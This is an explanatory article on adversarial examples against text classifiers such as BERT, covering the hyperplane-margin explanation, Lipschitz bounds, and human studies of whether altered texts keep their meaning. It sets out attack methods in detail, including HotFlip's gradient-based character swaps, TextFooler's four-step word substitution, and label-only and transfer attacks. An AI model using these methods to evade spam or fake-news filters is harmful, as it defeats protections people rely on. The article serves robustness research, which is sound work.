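# Adversarial Examples in Text Classification and the Hyperplane-Margin Explanation

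## Text classifiers, separating hyperplanes and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, and companies use them to sort customer reviews into praise and complaint. Most are neural networks, which compute a label through a long series of arithmetic operations involving millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on example texts until the network produces the right labels. Large language models can do the same job from a written instruction, but smaller specialised networks remain competitive. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared the two on four benchmarks of film reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries. The specialised networks matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, and were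 faster and cheaper.

Small edits that a person would barely notice can make even accurate versions of these networks change their answers. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of changing "breeze" to "wind" and "leaves" to "lEaves" in a sentence about a gentle breeze rustling the leaves.

One explanation for adversarial examples is geometric. A classifier separates its classes with flat surfaces called hyperplanes, and if these pass close to many texts, a small change is enough to move a text across one. Whether this explanation is right depends on what the surfaces are, which space they lie in and what counts as close in that space.

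### From words to a label

Suppose a classifier labels reviews such as "This film is not funny" as positive or negative. It uses BERT, the network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018) and that many later text classifiers follow.

BERT first splits the review into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. All further processing works on these tokens rather than the original words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). A common word like "funny" may well be a single token, while a misspelling such as "fnuny" breaks into several. BERT also puts a special marker at the front of every text.

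Each token then becomes a word embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. In the smaller version of BERT, the list has 768 entries. BERT adds two other lists to it, one encoding the token's position in the text and the other encoding which of two sentences the token belongs to, since some tasks involve pairs of sentences.

The embeddings go into the encoder, which has twelve layers. Each layer applies self-attention, which recomputes every token's list as a weighted mixture of the lists of all tokens in the text, so the list for "funny" comes to depend on the "not" before it. After the last layer, BERT uses the list for the marker at the front to represent the whole review. This list is the feature vector $h$.

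The last step is the classification head. For each class $a$ it holds a weight vector $w_a$, as long as $h$, and a single number $b_a$, the bias. The score of class $a$ is

$$s_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a,$$

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Devlin and colleagues leave the bias out; Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the same head with one, and the general form costs nothing. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Scores of 2.1 for negative and −0.4 for positive, say, become 92% and 8%, and the review gets the label "negative".

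With two classes, the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 of the network's roughly 110 million weights. Training adjusts the head and the rest of the network together, so it determines both where each text lies in feature space and where the boundary between the classes runs.

### The surface on which two classes tie

Two classes $a$ and $b$ tie when their scores are equal, that is, when

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h + b_a - b_b = 0.$$

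This is one linear equation in the entries of $h$. Its solutions would form a line if $h$ had two entries and a plane if it had three. Since $h$ has 768, they form a flat surface of 767 dimensions, called the separating hyperplane. The vector $w_a - w_b$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane.

That right angle gives the distance. Call the left-hand side of the equation the score gap. If $h$ moves a distance $t$ straight along $w_a - w_b$, the gap changes by $t\,\|w_a - w_b\|$, where the double bars mean the length of a vector. No other direction changes the gap as fast. The shortest way to a gap of zero therefore has length

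$$\frac{|(w_a - w_b)\cdot h + b_a - b_b|}{\|w_a - w_b\|}.$$

This is the feature margin when there are two classes. With more classes, it is the smallest such distance between the winning class and any rival. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the formula to look for the smallest change that fools an image classifier. The classifier's decision boundary is curved in pixel space, so the method replaces it with a flat approximation, steps onto that, and repeats.

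For example, if the weight difference is (3, 4), with no bias, and $h$ = (1, 0.5), the score gap is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. The length of (3, 4) is also 5, so the distance to the boundary is 1. The shortest step to the boundary has length 1 and points opposite to the weight difference, so it is (−0.6, −0.8). Adding it to $h$ gives (0.4, −0.3), which lies on the boundary because the gap there is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Any longer step in the same direction changes the label, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues overshoot by 2%.

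The distance from $h$ to the boundary is the score gap divided by the length of the weight difference, so a larger gap or a higher probability does not always mean a larger distance. Doubling the weight difference to (6, 8) doubles the gap to 10 and raises the winning class's probability from 99.3% to 99.995%. But it also doubles the length of the weight difference, so $h$ is still at distance 1 from the same line. With several classes, the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. If one class trails by 5 with a weight difference of length 5, its boundary is at distance 1, while if another trails by 6 with a weight difference of length 12, its boundary is at distance 0.5.

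### Flatness is not the fault

The boundary in feature space is always flat, and switching to the seemingly more natural rule of picking the class with the nearer centre would not avoid this. If each class's centre is, for example, the average of its feature vectors, the boundary is still a hyperplane.

Let the centres be $c_a$ and $c_b$. The rule picks $a$ when $\|h - c_a\|^2 < \|h - c_b\|^2$. Multiplied out, both sides contain the term $h \cdot h$, which cancels. What remains is

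$$2(c_a - c_b)\cdot h - (c_a \cdot c_a - c_b \cdot c_b) > 0.$$

This is the linear rule from before, with $w_a = 2c_a$ and $b_a = -c_a \cdot c_a$, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) point out in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. The midpoint between two centres satisfies the equation for a tie, and the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining them, so it is their perpendicular bisector. If the centres are (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), the weight difference is (6, 8) and the bias difference is 0, which gives the same line as in the example above, with $h$ at distance 1 from it.

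Ordinary classifiers can even come to follow the nearest-centre rule without being designed to. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) tracked image classifiers through long training and found that the number of test images on which the network's label differed from that of the nearest class average tended to zero. It is less clear how far this carries over to text. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the conditions for the effect, including equal numbers of samples in each class and labels without noise. A collection of emails with one spam message in fifty fails the first condition.

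The hyperplane's position is therefore what matters. Adding a bias of −4 to the example shifts the boundary parallel to itself, leaving it exactly as flat, but the score gap at $h$ drops from 5 to 1 and the distance from 1 to 0.2. Sourati and colleagues make an argument about position when they recommend networks that classify by prototypes, which are learned points in feature space that each represent a typical member of a class. They hold that prototypes implicitly widen the margin between classes.

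### Closeness in the text, the embeddings and the feature space

So far, "close" has meant close in feature space. But an attacker changes the text, and one can measure the size of that change in two other places.

In the text itself, the natural measure of distance is the number of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. One can also count changed words, and the two counts may differ a lot. For example, replacing "funny" with "amusing" changes one word but takes five character edits.

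In embedding space, the distance between two texts is the length of the difference between their vectors. A synonym may be near the original word, while a one-letter typo can be far away because the word breaks into different tokens. The typo may also add tokens, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues handle with a distance that counts each inserted vector by its length. Embedding space also differs from pixel space in a way that matters when evidence comes from images. Nearly every small change to an image's pixels yields another image, but there is usually no word between the embeddings of two words, so the boundary may pass very close to a review at a point that no text can reach.

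The encoder links embedding space to feature space, and the link has a limit. Write $\varphi$ for the encoder, $x$ for the embeddings of the original text and $x'$ for those of an altered one. The Lipschitz constant of the encoder is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair. In other words, $L$ is the most by which the encoder can stretch a distance. Now suppose the altered text gets a different label. Its feature vector must lie on a separating hyperplane or beyond it, so it has moved by at least the feature margin, $m$. Hence $m \le L\,\|x - x'\|$, and

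$$\|x - x'\| \ge \frac{m}{L}.$$

With a feature margin of 1 and $L$ = 10, no change to the embeddings smaller than 0.1 can alter the label. With $L$ = 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.001.

A large $m/L$ proves that a text is safe against small changes, but a small $m/L$ does not prove that it is fragile, since the encoder may stretch distances by the full factor $L$ only for other texts or in directions that do not lead to the boundary. The feature margin $m$ alone is a poor measure of robustness because it depends on the scale of the features. If every feature vector is multiplied by ten and the head's weights are divided by ten, $m$ and $L$ both become ten times larger, but the labels and the classifier's robustness stay the same.

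Researchers on image models have used this inequality for years. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, built encoders with $L$ of at most 1, so that the feature margin is a guaranteed distance in pixel space. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* against drawing conclusions from a large score margin unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small. An ordinary network may have a much larger score margin at a sample than a constrained one, yet a much smaller perturbation may be enough to change its prediction.

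Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention, which transformers such as BERT use, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs may be arbitrarily large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that a finite constant exists when the inputs stay within a fixed radius. Real text meets that condition because there are only finitely many possible inputs, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes. BERT, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The inequality therefore holds for BERT, though $L$ may be so large that the guarantee is useless.

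For one older type of network, all three measures fit into a single chain. Abad Rocamora and colleagues studied convolutional text classifiers, which slide a small window along the characters of a text. They proved that $k$ character edits change the score gap by at most

$$\|w_a - w_b\| \cdot K \cdot M \cdot k.$$

$M$ bounds how far one edit can move the embeddings, and $K$ is the product of the encoder layers' stretch factors. If all lengths are Euclidean, dividing the gap by $\|w_a - w_b\|$ gives the feature margin $m$, and changing the label takes at least $m/(KM)$ edits. With $m = 1$, $K = 2$ and $M = 0.2$, this bound is 2.5, so no two edits can change the label.

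### Two judges

A classifier can be right to change its label after a small edit. Replacing one letter turns "This film is not funny" into "This film is now funny", so the label should switch from negative to positive. A typo that produces "This film is not fnuny" leaves the meaning unchanged, so switching the label would be an error.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) require that the model, $f_1$, give the original text $x$ and the altered text $x^*$ different labels, while the human annotator, $f_2$, gives them the same one. They add that the two texts must be close in the features a human would use. If the change is too large, the text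 crosses the human's boundary as well as the model's and is no longer adversarial.

Researchers can test the human half of the definition. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) has people label both the original and the altered texts and compares their answers with the original labels. People make mistakes on the originals too, so only lower agreement on the altered texts shows that the edits spoiled the labels. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sets a stricter standard, that the edit should preserve the meaning, and proposes having judges rate this from 1 to 5. It argues against asking whether two sentences are "similar", since people may say yes to sentences that differ by only a few words but have different meanings, such as "not funny" and "now funny".

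Random noise is a change not chosen to fool the model, such as a typo or a random vector added to the embeddings. It may be just as large as an adversarial change, but it differs in direction. In the example with $h$ = (1, 0.5), a step of length 1 along (−0.6, −0.8) reaches the boundary. A step of the same length along (0.8, −0.6) runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the score gap at 5, and a step of that length in any other direction also fails to reach the boundary. Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial changes take fairly little computation to find, yet rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A classifier can thus handle ordinary typos well and still be easy to attack.

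### The hyperplane-margin explanation

According to the hyperplane-margin explanation, neural classifiers separate their classes with hyperplanes that lie close to the feature vectors of many samples. A small, well-chosen change to the text therefore moves such a sample to the wrong side of a hyperplane, while a human reader sees no reason to change the label.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this idea for text classifiers and concede that the argument behind it does not rigorously establish causality. The inequality $\|x - x'\| \ge m/L$ shows one gap in the argument. Suppose a change of 0.01 in the embeddings is enough to flip a label. The feature vector may lie only 0.01 from the hyperplane, with an encoder that preserves distances. Or it may lie at distance 1, as far from the hyperplane as the classes allow, with an encoder that stretches this change a hundredfold. The attack succeeds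 in both cases, but only the first fits the explanation that the hyperplane passes too close to the sample.

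## What attacks on text classifiers have shown

An attack is a program that searches for a small edit that makes a classifier change its label. If it succeeds by changing five words, the input margin of that text, counted in words, is at most five. The margin may still be small when an attack fails, since a better search might find an edit that this one missed. The results also depend on which edits count as harmless, and researchers disagree about that.

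### Why text is harder to perturb than images

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly without any viewer noticing. The usual method uses the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and its gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, tried this on a classifier that reads text one character at a time and sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The recipe changed the label of an entry about a Suzuki motorcycle from means of transportation to "Company", but it also filled the spaces between the words with stray letters, which made the entry unreadable. When the researchers changed only the few characters with the largest gradients, the text still contained obvious errors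 such as "matorcycle".

The trouble is that the smallest possible edit to a text is one whole character, and a reader can see it.

Because every edit to a text is visible, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* proposes four other limits that may apply to an attacker, and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Starting the line with "Am I gonna" preserves both but may make a reader suspicious. The fourth limit is on the number of changed characters. Which limits matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist needs good grammar to get an essay past a checker, while people who download an illegal copy of a book may not care that someone has visibly tampered with it.

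### Changing characters

A well-chosen misspelling can make a text classifier choose the wrong label. When Liang and colleagues replaced "film" with "flim" once in an entry about the film *Maisie*, the classifier went from 99.6% confidence that the entry described a film to 99.0% confidence that it described a company. Inserting the word "historic" into an entry about Uganda's stock exchange changed the label from company to building. Deleting words worked less well. Removing "British" from an entry about a television series lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the label. Other attacks insert whole phrases, including trigger phrases that mislead a classifier on almost any text.

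Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, adapted the gradient recipe to letters. They represent the character at each position as a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet: 1 for the symbol that is there and 0 for all the others. Replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ sets the entry for $a$ to 0 and the entry for $b$ to 1. If $J$ is the loss and $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the two entries, the loss changes by roughly

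$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

HotFlip uses the derivatives of the classifier's loss to estimate the effect of swapping one letter for another. If the derivative is 0.2 for the present letter and 1.5 for its replacement, the swap should raise the loss by about 1.3. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so the attacker can estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible swaps, which the attacker would otherwise have to try one by one. To combine several edits, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each step and extends each of them.

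HotFlip attacked a character-level classifier that sorts AG News stories into four topics. It fooled the classifier on 98.16% of the stories that had been classified correctly. In a run that allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, the attack needed to change 4.18% on average. In one story about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from world news to science and technology. The classifier's confidence was 57% in the right label before the change and 95% in the wrong label after it. An attack that tried random character changes did much worse.

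Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the vector that the classifier computes for an altered word with its vectors for ordinary words. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the closest five. A one-character edit can thus move the network's representation of the text a long way.

The alterations affected readers far less than they affected the classifier. When people labelled 600 stories, half of them altered, their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones. HotFlip only makes edits that produce non-words, which is a weakness of such attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* leaves character attacks out of its tests because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them.

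Swapping whole words avoids this weakness but may change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a sentiment classifier, requiring the new word to be very similar to the old one and have the same part of speech. This changed the classifier's label on only 41 texts, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one, the classifier labelled an unfavourable review "positive" after "a good name for a movie" became "a terrific name". Attacks with looser rules succeed much more often.

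### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, the best-known of these attacks. TextFooler needs no knowledge of the classifier's weights, only the scores it returns for any text. It works in four steps.

1. It ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If a review scores 90% for "positive", 55% without "gripping" and 88% without "film", then "gripping" is the word to attack first. TextFooler leaves out very common words such as "the".
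2. It proposes replacements. For the most important word, it looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word embeddings designed so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It drops candidates that are not similar enough or that are a different part of speech.
3. It checks the sentence. A separate network turns the text before and after the swap into two vectors, and TextFooler discards the swap if the vectors point in directions that are too different.
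4. It stops or continues. If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar and stops. If none does, it makes the swap that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

In one film review, the swaps were "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". They turned the label from negative to positive.

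Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. They attacked three kinds of classifier: a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that processes words in order and keeps a running memory) and BERT. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy before and under attack, with the average percentage of words changed in brackets.

| Dataset (average length) | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
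|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (20 words) | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7) |
| Film reviews, full length (215 words) | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1) |
| Yelp reviews (152 words) | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9) |
| AG News (43 words) | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0) |
| Fake news detection (885 words) | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7) |

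On full-length film reviews, changing seven or eight words out of 215 was enough to reduce the convolutional network's accuracy to zero. BERT held up better but still lost most of its accuracy. On the one-sentence reviews, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 87%. The fake news detectors held up best because the attack worked mostly in one direction. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier and much harder to do the reverse.

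In a control experiment, the researchers had TextFooler pick the words to replace at random, but kept the share of words changed and the method of choosing replacements the same. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on the one-sentence reviews and 80.8% on AG News. So the number of changed words alone does not explain the damage done by the normal attack, which finds the few words that mostly determine BERT's decision.

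### Replacements from a language model

TextFooler looks up synonyms without considering the sentence around the word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes replacements from BERT, which was trained to predict missing words from their context. The attack ranks the words much as TextFooler does, then feeds BERT the complete text and takes its most likely predictions at each position. It does not hide the word first, because with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well predict "dog". BERT also does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the researchers remove antonyms with a dictionary.

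This attack changed fewer words than TextFooler. On Yelp, it cut BERT's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler changed 12.8%. On fake news, it cut accuracy to 15.5% by changing about ten words in an article of 885. *BAE* (2020) uses the same idea, and the study's judges rated its texts as more grammatical than TextFooler's. But a word that fits the sentence may still have the wrong meaning, which became the main problem with this family of attacks.

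### A genetic algorithm in 2026

TextFooler and BERT-Attack both go through the words in order of importance and never undo a swap. A genetic algorithm instead keeps many altered versions of the text at once, combines the better ones and discards the rest. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) presents such an attack, called GAversary.

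Each version is a list of swaps, such as "word 2 becomes 'apples'". The search starts with versions that contain up to five random swaps. It then picks pairs of versions as parents, favouring those that bring the classifier closest to an error. A new version inherits each of its parents' swaps with a probability of one half and receives one new swap. For the new swap, the program chooses a word at random, collects replacements that suit the neighbouring words, and takes the one that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label. The search stops when the label changes or after a fixed number of rounds.

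On one-sentence film reviews, GAversary cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 76.8% to 5.8%. BAE cut it to 27.6%, and A2T, an attack from 2021, cut it to 44.3%. GAversary changed 21.4% of the words, compared with 12.9% for BAE and 13.7% for A2T. GAversary also cut BERT's accuracy on the same reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%. It was much weaker on AG News, where BERT still classified 73.2% of the stories correctly.

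These results do not show that attacks have become much stronger since 2019. TextFooler had already cut a similar convolutional network's accuracy to 2.8% on one-sentence reviews while changing 14.3% of the words, though the comparison is loose because the two papers use different checks and models. Singh and colleagues also did not have people judge the altered texts, and they report some obvious mistakes, such as "the" becoming "per". They attacked small specialised networks, but similar edits can also mislead large language models that do the same job.

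### What the attacker can see

HotFlip needs the classifier's weights because it computes gradients. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and GAversary need only the classifier's scores, and identify which words matter by submitting many altered texts. Against BERT, TextFooler submitted an average of 166 versions of each one-sentence film review and 1,134 of each full-length one.

When a service returns only a label, deleting one word usually reveals nothing because the label stays the same. Label-only attacks therefore tend to start by swapping words until the text crosses the decision boundary and gets the wrong label, however odd it becomes. They then restore original words or find closer synonyms as long as the label stays wrong. Singh and colleagues cite two such methods from 2022, TextHoaxer and TextHacker.

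An attacker who cannot query the target can build adversarial texts against another model and hope that they transfer. Jin and colleagues took full-length film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one of three classifiers (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT) and tested them on the other two. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the texts that fooled the convolutional network, almost the same as its accuracy of 90.9% on ordinary reviews. The largest effect was on the convolutional network, which correctly labelled 74.9% of the texts made against the LSTM, compared with 89.2% of ordinary reviews. Transfer was stronger when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with accuracy on the transferred texts between 49.4% and 67.7%. For the reviews at least, most successful edits seem to exploit something particular to one model.

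### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Researchers who present a new attack usually report that human readers still give the altered texts their original labels. Jin and colleagues had two judges label TextFooler's altered texts, and their labels matched the original ones for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports equivalent figures of 94% and 91% for a different attack.

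Independent checks were less favourable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* collected ratings of whether edits preserved meaning, on a five-point scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and an earlier genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found new errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and human accuracy fell to 71.5%. One swap changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

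Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined why the swaps go wrong in PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Many words have several senses, and PWWS ignores which one applies. In "I highly recommend it", PWWS may replace "recommend" with "commend", which matches the intended sense, or with "urge", which is a synonym only in another sense. Of 26,600 swaps, 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used a synonym for a wrong one.

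The automatic checks miss many of these errors. Chiang and Lee found that word-embedding similarity hardly separates synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong sense. The network that compares whole sentences gave antonym swaps about the same similarity to the original as synonym swaps.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, made the strongest claim. They asked people to rate single swaps from four attacks on a scale from 1 to 7, and counted a swap as valid if its average score reached 5, "somewhat agree" that the meaning stays the same. With the surrounding words visible, 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, and 3% of BAE's did. The researchers then counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If each swap is valid with probability $p$, and $p(i)$ is the share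 of attacks that make $i$ swaps, the share of valid attacks is about

$$\sum_i p(i)\,p^i.$$

If each swap independently has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the text's meaning.

This estimate assumes that swaps succeed or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overstates how many texts are fully valid, partly because readers become less tolerant as changes pile up. But it could also be too low if some texts receive only good swaps and others only bad ones.

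More importantly, preserving the meaning may not be the right test. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT switched its label from positive to negative. The new phrase is odd and does not mean quite the same thing, but few readers would take it as negative.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* tested whether people still give altered texts the expected label. Its 378 participants, more than in any earlier study of such attacks, read short reviews that nine word-swapping attacks had altered to fool a smaller relative of BERT. They gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The results varied widely between attacks. For BAE the figure was 55.4%, little better than guessing between two labels. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, and the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.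 Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

This allows a rough estimate of how many texts kept their label. If readers are right about 88.78% of the texts whose sentiment is intact, and the attacks reversed the sentiment of all the others, readers give those others the expected label only 11.22% of the time. The observed figures then imply that 78% of all altered texts, and 96% of TextFooler's, are intact. If the damaged texts are instead ambiguous and readers guess, the shares are 56% and 93%. So for short reviews, most of TextFooler's successes are adversarial examples in the usual sense, even if they read badly.

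### How much remains under stricter rules

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tightened TextFooler's limits on edits and measured how many attacks still succeeded. It raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. People now agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning, but the success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Removing it raised the success rate on one-sentence film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

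Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes add up. When they compared each version with the original under the same limits, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

Neither set of strict results is exact. Hauser and colleagues point out that a limit of 0.9 on word similarity also excludes swaps that people accept. Chiang and Lee, however, found that the stricter TextFooler often just changes the form of a verb, and that the grammar checker misses most such errors. In a test with an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per text, it detected an average of 0.97. These edits are ungrammatical but hardly change the meaning, so a classifier that changes its label because of them is still making a mistake.

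Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied the strictest filter. They generated texts with several attacks on five language tasks and kept a text with swapped or misspelled words only if it fooled three different models and had at most 15% of its words changed. At least four of five annotators also had to agree on the original label. After filtering, TextFooler's success rate on sentiment fell from 95.4% to 9.0%, and no attack's success rate exceeded 11% on any task.

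Wang and colleagues' own breakdown does not support the claim in their abstract that around 90% of the generated texts change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Between 60% and 80% of the texts dropped out before anyone read them, because they changed too many words or did not fool all three models. Of the texts that people read, between 30% and 50% passed.

The texts that passed were difficult for other models too. On the benchmark's TextFooler swaps, the larger version of BERT averaged 42.0%, and DeBERTa, the model with the best overall score, averaged 65.1%. Models therefore share some weaknesses, even though most edits fool only the model the attacker targeted. These scores don't measure how common such texts are, because Wang and colleagues selected the texts for fooling several models.

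The number of successful attacks therefore depends on the rule for what counts as a success. Out of 1,000 one-sentence film reviews, BERT classifies about 860 correctly, and TextFooler flips about 745 of these. If the altered review only has to keep its label for a human reader, roughly 700 of the flips count. If people must also agree that the edit preserves the meaning, about 90 do. That last figure comes from a search that only swaps single words, and an attack that rephrased whole sentences might find more.

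## The view that class boundaries run close to many samples

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by swapping a few words in each review. According to the hyperplane-margin explanation, the reviews whose labels changed were already close to a class boundary. This only restates the result unless there is a reason why samples end up near boundaries, and supporters offer two. In a space with many dimensions, a boundary can pass near the centre of each class and still separate the classes accurately. A boundary can also tilt towards the samples without mislabelling more of them.

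### Splitting the error under attack

An attacker can get a wrong label for a text in two cases. Either the classifier mislabels the original, so that no edit is necessary, or it labels the original correctly but gives another label to some text within the attacker's reach. The reach might be all texts with at most five changed words, or all vectors within a distance $r$. Let $X$ be a random text, $Y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. If no edit within reach changes the correct label, the error under attack is

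$$P\big(f(X)\neq Y\big)+P\big(f(X)=Y \text{ and } f(x')\neq f(X)\text{ for some } x' \text{ within reach}\big).$$

A classifier's error under attack is its ordinary error plus the share of texts that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attack to push them across it. For BERT on the film reviews, the ordinary error is 14.0% and the error under TextFooler's attack is 88.5%, so that share is 74.5%.

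In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) credit this split to earlier work and study a quantity similar to the right term, the boundary susceptibility probability $B_r$. It is the probability that the classifier gives two different labels within distance $r$ of a random sample. Unlike the right term, $B_r$ also counts samples that the classifier gets wrong, so it depends only on where the samples lie and where the boundary runs. A large $B_r$ means that many samples are close to the boundary.

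They prove that $B_r$ and the ordinary error together determine the error under attack to within a factor of two. Let $E_0$ be the amount by which a two-class classifier's ordinary error exceeds that of the best possible classifier, and $E_r$ the amount by which its error under attack exceeds the same benchmark. Then

$$\tfrac12\,(E_0+B_r)\;\le\;E_r\;\le\;E_0+B_r.$$

The factor of two comes from samples whose correct label is uncertain. Suppose that 90% of reviews with a given wording are positive. If the classifier gives one label everywhere within the attacker's reach, an attack adds nothing to its error. If it gives both labels, the attacker can force an error whichever label is correct, so the error is 100%, compared with 10% for the best classifier without an attack. The excess error is 90 percentage points here and between 50 and 100 in general.

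This accounting does not yet support the hyperplane-margin explanation, because the right-hand term is large whenever attacks succeed, whether the hyperplane runs close to the feature vectors or the encoder magnifies small edits. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether boundary susceptibility explains why neural networks are much more sensitive in some directions than in others.

Their theory does show that an accurate classifier may need boundaries close to some samples. Suppose the majority label flips from negative to positive in a narrow stretch of the input space and then flips back. A classifier that ignores the stretch mislabels most of the samples in it. A classifier that follows it has a boundary at each end, and every sample within $r$ of either end becomes vulnerable. If the stretch has width $h$ and the positive label's lead there is about $h$ too, ignoring it adds roughly $h^2$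 to the error rate, while following it makes a fraction of roughly $r$ of all samples vulnerable. With $r = 0.01$, following the stretch reduces the total of errors and vulnerable samples only if the stretch is wider than about 0.1.

In a simulation with 400 samples, Zhang and colleagues tuned one classifier for ordinary accuracy and another for accuracy under attack. As the attacker's reach grew, $B_r$ rose sharply for the first classifier but stayed much lower for the second, whose ordinary error rose only modestly. Because the data had one dimension, the simulation cannot show how much of the closeness between samples and class boundaries in a large text classifier is avoidable.

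### Accuracy with a narrow gap

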